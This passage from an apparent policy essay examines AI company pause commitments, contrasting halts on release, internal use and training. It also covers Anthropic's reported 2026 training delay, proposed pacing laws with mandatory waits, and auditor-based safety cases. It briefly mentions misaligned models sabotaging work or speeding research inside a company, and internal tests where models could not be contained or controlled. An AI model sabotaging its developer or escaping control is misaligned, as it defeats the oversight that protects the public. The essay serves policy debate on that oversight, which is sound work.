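A promise to stop is incomplete unless it specifies which activity will stop. A company can halt the public release of a model, its use by staff, or the training of its successor.

| Activity halted | Dangers this reduces | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Theft of the model, sabotage inside the company, faster AI research |
| Internal use as well | Sabotage and faster research, in addition | Theft of the model |
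| Further training as well | New dangers from stronger models, in addition | Theft of models that already exist |

The 2023 policy covered all three. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model, including use by its own staff, from the risks of possessing one. Version 2.2 kept the distinction but allowed training to continue once the required security was in place, even if the filters for public use were not ready. That is reasonable if theft is the only danger from an unreleased model, but less so if the model is helping to build its successor.

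Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes an unreleased system, "Model 2". Customers could not misuse it, but staff could use it inside the company, where a misaligned model might do the most damage. The current policy covers such models mainly by requiring disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

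In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release these models, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A rule that only forbids release could make matters worse if it led a company to use its most dangerous models for research where few outsiders can see them.

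Reports of Anthropic's own decision on 30 November had the same ambiguity. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. A delay in training usually delays the release too, whereas a company that pauses only releases can keep training and using stronger models.

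No rule required this delay, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The delay weakens the argument that a company cannot afford to pause alone, at least when the pause lasts only a few weeks. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

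The decision also lacked a clear condition for restarting. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders will therefore know when Anthropic will reconsider, but not what progress it requires by then.

### Giving the decision to somebody else

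An AI company that commits to pausing would need somebody outside its management to enforce that commitment, even if management later changed its mind. Anthropic increasingly argues for this itself. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it wrote that laws requiring transparency were no longer sufficient and that governments had to play a larger role.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps towards the slowdown he called for in September. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of progress, and the United States would try to coordinate with China. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, who can see much more than readers of a published report but cannot order a halt.

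In November Amodei outlined legislation that would go further. It would require independent testing and auditing, require risk assessments even for internal training runs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself.

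A compulsory wait avoids some of the difficulties of other thresholds because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to apply it. Someone still has to decide which models are "significantly more powerful", and a developer might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. The length of the wait also matters. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by 50% to 75%, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 12%. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the previous model.

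Some critics think the plan gives the government too much power or the wrong companies an advantage. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had warned two weeks earlier that nobody knew what "pacing" meant in practice, and that policymakers might adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first.

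A different proposal would let outside auditors halt development whenever a company's safety case failed to convince them. Westover (2026) argues against it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Auditors who judge only deployments would overlook other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods, and might intervene too late. Westover compares late intervention to braking only when a car is near a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under pressure to approve, and companies might continue as before with an official endorsement.

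The second objection is more serious. An independent auditor has less reason than the company to accept a weak argument, but still needs a standard for judging it. If no convincing case is possible, the auditor will stop either every sufficiently capable model or none, depending on how strictly they apply the rule. Legislators who want to stop all such models could more simply prohibit them until somebody finds a way to show that they are safe.

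A national law would also leave competition between countries unresolved. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Even this plan, which is much stricter than anything Anthropic has promised, has a clause about competitors, and the American government would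 have to decide when that clause applied.
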